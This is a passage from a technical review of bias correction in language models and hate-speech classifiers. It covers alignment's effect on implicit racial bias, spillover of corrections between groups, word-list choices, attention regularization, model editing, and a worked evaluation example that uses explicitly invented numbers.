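Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. The increase depended on how the model interpreted the words. When the implicit prompts used names that suggest race, such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the aligned model's figure was 38.5%, a bias in the opposite direction. When the prompts made clear that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as without the clarification.

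To see which meaning the model represented, the researchers turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They then measured how the insertion changed the probability of each answer:

$$r=\Delta P(\text{colour})-\Delta P(\text{race})$$

A positive value means the vectors point to colour more than race. For the aligned model, *r* was 0.188 when the prompt was ambiguous, compared with 0.189 when it was explicitly about colour and −0.345 when it contained names. For the base model, *r* was −0.022 on the ambiguous prompt, so its vectors favoured neither meaning strongly. Sun and colleagues propose that alignment trains a model to avoid stereotypes when it detects that race is involved, but also makes it less likely to detect this when a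 word is ambiguous.

They tested the idea by making the aligned model more aware of race. Replacing the vectors for "black" and "white" with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that use the two words as racial terms lowered it to 42.4%. Changing the early layers worked better than changing the late ones and also cut explicit bias from 61.1% to 11.5%. These results are stronger evidence than the correlation because they come from changing the representation and observing the effect.

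The 91.4% figure is harder to interpret. If the aligned model takes "black" to mean a colour, it may pair the word with "guilty" because of what the colour symbolises in ordinary text. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to readers, but associations counted this way don't show that the model became more prejudiced against Black people, and the result for names suggests that it didn't. The explanation also draws on two different models. Alignment had largely removed explicit bias from the 70B model, but the aligned 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts.

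In this case, a correction to one use of a word did not carry over to another use of the same word. With contextual vectors, a correction can carry over less well between two occurrences of one word than between two different words in similar sentences.

Some later models show much less implicit bias when they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a similar word-pairing test for 15 stereotypes, scored from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. Reasoning lowered the average score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130 and its non-reasoning GPT-4.1 scored 0.413, although these two models may differ in other ways. Reasoning made no significant difference to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It helped least with stereotypes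 about skin tone, and Apsel and Jones suggest this is because words like "dark" and "light" also have meanings unrelated to people. That explanation fits the idea that bias is harder to correct when words are ambiguous.

### Does spillover follow similarity?

In the hand-solved classifier, a correction affects other words in proportion to their similarity to the corrected one. If the same applied to categories, debiasing gender should have the largest effect on the other category that the model represents most like gender. Testing this requires measuring, in the same model, how similar the categories are before the correction and how much each one changes afterwards. None of the spillover studies above compares the two. Chand and colleagues offer entanglement as an explanation for their results but do not measure it.

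Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the directions for gender bias and racial bias in an aligned model, well above the similarity in its base version. If this is typical, alignment makes the directions for different biases more similar, and correcting one bias may be more likely to affect others. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, computed a separate direction for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B, which would allow 28 such comparisons, but they left interactions between the categories to future work.

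The shared directions that Lin and colleagues found don't prove that the categories have a common structure, because their method would produce some directions even if the categories had nothing in common. It stacks the bias directions for each category and extracts the strongest components. For two directions of length 1 with cosine *c*, the squared strengths of the components are 1 + *c* and 1 − *c*. When *c* is 0, the components are equally strong, and neither is more "shared" than the other. The improvement on socioeconomic status is better evidence of a common structure, although it doesn't measure how similar that category was to the other three.

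The figures from Paraschou and colleagues provide a rough test of whether spillover follows similarity. If it does, questions about transgender people should have gained the most, because they are probably the closest to the gender questions used in training, and BBQ puts both in the same category. Among the nine categories left out of training, their gain ranked first in Llama, fourth in Mistral and eighth in Qwen. These rankings show no consistent pattern, although the categories started from different levels of accuracy, which affects how much each could improve.

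The results for physical appearance are even harder to explain by word similarity. Llama's accuracy fell by 14 points on the ambiguous BBQ questions and rose by 20 on the clear ones. Yet both versions of a question describe the same people in the same terms, and the clear version just adds some information, so those terms are about as similar to the gender terms in the training questions in one version as in the other. A general shift towards naming a person would produce this pattern in any category, whether or not its words resemble those for gender.

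## Choosing which words to correct and checking the rest

Nobody can yet reliably predict which other words a correction will change, so engineers have to choose carefully which words to correct. Cai and colleagues recommended a short list to limit unintended changes, and relied on the correction spreading to the words left out. The alternative is to list as many groups as possible, so that no group has to depend on the correction spreading.

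### Short lists and long lists

The most direct evidence about leaving words off the list comes from Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. They trained BERT to detect misogynistic tweets and applied Kennedy and colleagues' SOC penalty, once with the full list and once without "women" and "woman". They tested the classifiers on template sentences containing 12 terms for women. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% is chance.

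| Training method | AUC on templates (%) | F1 on real tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 70.97 | 70.21 |
| SOC penalty, full list | 78.11 | 60.47 |
| SOC penalty, "women" and "woman" left out | 68.58 | 43.65 |
| Entropy regularization, no list | 80.08 | 70.83 |

With the two words left off the list, the corrected classifier did worse than plain BERT. The remaining words were mostly about religion, race and sexual orientation, and correcting them evidently did not help with sentences about women.

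The full list's result, however, offers some support for short lists. Only two of the 12 test terms were on it, yet the average over all 12 rose by 7.1 points. If only those two had improved, each would have had to gain 43 points, which is possible only if both started below about 57%. Some unlisted synonyms therefore probably improved too. Results with the penalty varied widely between the ten training runs, so this is only weak evidence that one or two listed words may be enough to help a group and that a group with none can lose out.

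A list in a prompt can also harm a group it omits. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* describes a test in which four language models classified the same statements about seven groups, with and without a definition of hate speech that lists protected characteristics but doesn't mention immigration status. When given the definition, Hy4 Preview missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught without the definition. The reason given in its output was that immigrants were not on the list.

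Correcting a long list of terms can make a model treat some of them worse. When Garg and colleagues replaced all listed terms with one placeholder, the toxicity score of "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61 and that of "Some people are Muslim" from 0.46 to 0.61. Their strongest penalty raised the score of the "straight" sentence only to 0.14, but it also widened the average gap between identity terms in the share of toxic comments the model caught, from 0.082 to 0.112.

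These methods make listed words more alike, so a word the classifier already treated well can only be treated worse. The SOC penalty, by contrast, pulls each listed word's attribution towards zero. In the hand-solved classifier, listing the overcorrected neighbour would have stopped its score at zero. A longer list can prevent some overcorrection with this kind of penalty.

Engineers can extend a list of identity terms by looking for similar words. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (2022), Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues used word embeddings to find more pairs of identity terms, then replaced, hid or swapped the terms in training texts. This improved a counterfactual fairness score on two tasks. A person still needs to check the extended list, because words similar to an identity term can include insults.

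None of these studies varied only the length of the word list. A proper test would train the same classifier with one, three and ten words per group, using the same random seeds. The algebra for two corrected words suggests that adding near-synonyms would change little, and that the number of groups covered would matter more than the number of words.

### Training without a list

The last row of the table is Attanasio and colleagues' own method, which needs no list during training. In each layer, BERT computes a token's new vector from a weighted average over all the tokens in the text. If *aᵢⱼ* is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, the entropy of its attention is

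$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

Entropy is highest when the weights are equal. With four tokens, weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.33, and equal weights give 1.39. The training loss rewards high entropy:

$$L=L_C-\alpha\sum_{\ell}H^{\ell}$$

Here *L_C* is the classification loss, *H*ˡ is the average entropy in layer *ℓ*, and α sets the strength of the reward. The idea is that a classifier pays too little attention to the surrounding words when it has learned to treat "girl" as evidence of hate.

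On a collection of tweets about many groups, this raised AUC from 69.4% to 74.3%. On Italian tweets, AUC rose from 47.3% to 48.6%, which is still below chance.

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, disputed the reasoning. They argued that spreading a classifier's attention can introduce stereotypes if the words it concentrates on are free of them. They multiplied the raw attention scores of trained models by a number β, where values below 1 spread attention and values above 1 concentrate it. On the same collection of sexist and non-sexist tweets, the best value was 0.5 for BERT but 4 for RoBERTa. They still needed a word list to choose β, because they measured fairness by swapping gendered words in template sentences.

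*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, training BERT to attend to the words that annotators marked as the reason for their label. Compared with published results for plain BERT, the AUC that reflects missed hate against identity groups rose from 0.757 to 0.835. The AUC that reflects false positives hardly changed (0.709 to 0.718), and the AUC for telling hateful from harmless posts about the same group fell from 0.762 to 0.714. The attention penalty applied only to offensive and hateful posts, so it gave the classifier no direct guidance about identity terms in harmless ones.

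For models that generate text, *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes a method that compares demographic groups to find adjectives and nouns that induce stereotypes. It then identifies the neurons responsible and fixes their values just before the model predicts the next token. Engineers no longer have to list the words themselves, but they still have to decide which groups to compare.

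### Protecting neutral words

Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Elephant in the Room* how a correction can damage words it doesn't protect. They started from DPCE, a 2021 method that makes the contextual vectors of neutral words, such as "nurse", perpendicular to those of gendered words, such as "she". A second loss term keeps the vectors in sentences with gendered words close to their original positions. DPCE has no such term for sentences with neutral words, so the vectors in those sentences can move a long way.

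Guo and colleagues therefore added a loss for the neutral words and required it to stay below a limit ε:

$$L_{\text{ntr}}=\sum_{x\in N}\sum_{w\in x}\|E_{\text{new}}(w,x)-E_{\text{old}}(w,x)\|^2\le\varepsilon$$

*N* is the set of sentences that contain neutral words, and *E*(*w*, *x*) is the vector of word *w* in sentence *x*. The table shows StereoSet results for the larger version of BERT. As before, a stereotype score of 50 is neutral.

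| Version | Language modelling: gender items | all items | Stereotype score: gender items | all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.54 | 84.40 | 63.24 | 58.83 |
| DPCE for gender | 84.89 | 70.56 | 59.41 | 53.38 |
| The same, neutral words protected | 84.45 | 79.30 | 59.95 | 54.00 |
| Warmth and competence, neutral words protected | 85.52 | 84.34 | 61.06 | 55.59 |

DPCE lowered the language modelling score by 14 points over all items, although it seems almost harmless on the gender items alone. Protecting the neutral words recovered about 9 of those points and kept most of the reduction in stereotypes. The benefit was smaller in Llama 3.2 1B, where the overall score was 93.3 originally, 85.7 after DPCE and 87.3 with protection.

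The last row is a group-agnostic correction, which names no social group. It relies on a theory from psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence, so it separates "nurse" from words like "caring" and "intelligent" rather than from "she". Guo and colleagues argue that this indirectly weakens the links between neutral words and many groups at once.

The method still depends on lists, with 100 words for warmth, competence and their opposites and about 200 neutral words. (The published lists have "dependent" under competence and "independent" under incompetence, apparently swapped.) The stereotype score for religion was 59.94 before any correction, 59.28 after correction with the full list, and 60.89 when Guo and colleagues removed the neutral words most specific to religion. StereoSet has few items on religion, so these differences are weak evidence, but they suggest that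 the choice of neutral words also affects which groups benefit.

### Planning changes to the neighbours

Huang and colleagues (June 2026) went further and planned the changes to neighbouring facts together with the edit. For each edit, their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), first uses logical rules to generate a set of related facts that should change, and assembles a second set of facts that should stay the same.

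JNO then plans a new output vector *vᵢ* for the edited fact and each related one. As in ROME, *kᵢ* is the fact's key and *W* the layer's present weights, so *Wkᵢ* is the present output. The plan minimises

$$\sum_i-\log P(o_i\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\|v_i-Wk_i\|^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\|v_i-v_j\|^2$$

The first term makes each vector produce the right new answer, *oᵢ*. The second keeps changes small, especially for facts whose keys are close to a protected key. Here *dᵢ* is the highest absolute cosine between the fact's key and any protected key. The third discourages very different outputs for facts with similar keys, because one small change to the weights can't produce them. The coefficient *sᵢⱼ* grows as two keys get closer.

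Before changing the model, JNO checks whether the planned vectors would produce the new answers. An answer fails if its tokens have an average probability below roughly 25%. JNO cancels the edit if the main answer fails or if more than one related answer fails. It applies the remaining edits with AlphaEdit.

On 839 edits to Llama 3 8B, JNO beat the best of nine other methods by 5 to 9 points on three measures of whether related facts changed correctly, and by about 14 points on two measures of whether other facts stayed the same. However, 96.2% of its edits succeeded, compared with 99.2% for the best other method.

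Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the second term, the two preservation scores fell by 16 and 19 points. Without the third term, the scores for related facts fell by about 11 points. Without the check, JNO still beat the other methods on four of the five measures. The check cancelled only 3.7% of the edits but raised all five scores by about 6 points. This is presumably because the edits accumulate in one model, so a bad edit also damages facts around later edits.

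JNO is also a list method, because it accounts for only the facts in its two sets. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee correct changes to other facts, and that a stronger test would hold out some related facts. They tested it on facts, not identity terms. An engineer adapting it to "muslims" might put "islamic" and "moslems" in the set to change and slurs for Muslims in the set to preserve.

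Their mathematics shows that protecting one key limits how much a similar key can be corrected. If the protected key's output must not change at all, a weight change of limited size can achieve at most √(1 − *d*²) of its usual effect on the corrected key, where *d* is the cosine between the two keys. That is 60% for a cosine of 0.8 and 31% for 0.95. Protecting a slur that the model represents almost like "muslims" would therefore require a weaker correction or a much larger change to the weights, which could affect other words.

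### Debiasing the embeddings first

Cai and colleagues also advised separating identity terms from emotionally charged words before fine-tuning, which would work in the hand-solved classifier. If a correction lowers the score of "muslims" by 0.6, an insult's score falls by 0.24 when its cosine with "muslims" is 0.4, but by only 0.06 when the cosine is 0.1.

However, fine-tuning on toxicity labels can undo this separation by moving identity terms and insults closer together, as happened with "gay" in Liu and Avci's network. Engineers should therefore measure the cosines again just before starting the correction.

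Results in finished systems are mixed. Debiased static vectors made one hate-speech classifier miss more hate against women. Correcting a pretrained model before fine-tuning has not consistently reduced gender bias in the resulting system unless engineers also intervened in another way. The best support for early separation comes from Lu and colleagues, who separated harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Separating specific kinds of text that need different treatment is a narrower aim than removing a general bias direction. For hate speech, the equivalent would be to separate "muslims" from slurs for Muslims.

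### A worked check

Whichever method engineers choose, they need to test words they did not correct. Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, they correct "muslims" and "jews" and, before seeing any results, choose six other words to test. They test each identity term in the same 100 harmless and 100 hateful templates, and each unrelated word in 100 harmless and 100 hateful ordinary posts. "Before" means an uncorrected classifier trained for equally long from the same starting weights. The table shows the average number of errors over five random seeds.

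| Word | Type | False positives before | after | Missed hate before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| muslims | corrected | 40 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| jews | corrected | 34 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| moslems | close neighbour | 30 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| arabs | close neighbour | 10 | 4 | 14 | 34 |
| women | distant identity term | 12 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| lesbians | distant identity term | 28 | 26 | 12 | 12 |
| football | unrelated | 3 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
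| music | unrelated | 3 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| **Average** | | **20** | **10** | **14** | **17** |

On average, the correction halves false positives and raises accuracy from 83% to 86.5%, while missed hate rises by only 3 posts in 100. But the classifier now misses 34 of 100 hateful posts about Arabs, up from 14. The word "arabs" had little bias to remove and lost too much of its score, like the mildly biased neighbour in the hand-solved classifier. The stable results for "football" and "music" suggest that the classifier has not become less likely to predict hate in general.

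*Same Sentence, Different Construct* offers a measure that exposes such a group. It takes the error rate for group *g* and subtracts the average error rate for the other groups on the same templates:

$$\text{excess}(g)=r_g-\frac{\text{sum of the other groups' rates}}{n-1}$$

Here *r_g* is the share of templates that the classifier gets wrong for group *g*, and *n* is the number of groups. If the six identity terms are the groups, the excess of missed hate for "arabs" rises from 0.8 to 20 percentage points. Real classifiers also have such gaps. Hy4 Preview had a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, but its excess of missed hate for women was 8.3 points. Adding the definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic reduced this to 6.7 points, but the change was not significant.

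The results for individual seeds show which differences are reliable. Here are the changes in missed hate for two of the words:

| Word | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arabs | +19 | +22 | +15 | +22 | +22 | +20 | 16 to 24 |
| muslims | +6 | −3 | +4 | −2 | +5 | +2 | −3 to 7 |

The harm to "arabs" appears with every seed, but the small increase for "muslims" could be due to chance. The main table has 16 comparisons, so about one could look significant by chance, and the engineers should repeat any surprising result with new seeds and new sentences.

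They could then add "arabs" to the list, so that the penalty pulls the word's attribution back towards zero, or add more hateful posts about Arabs to the training data. Either change can affect other words, so they would have to run the whole check again.
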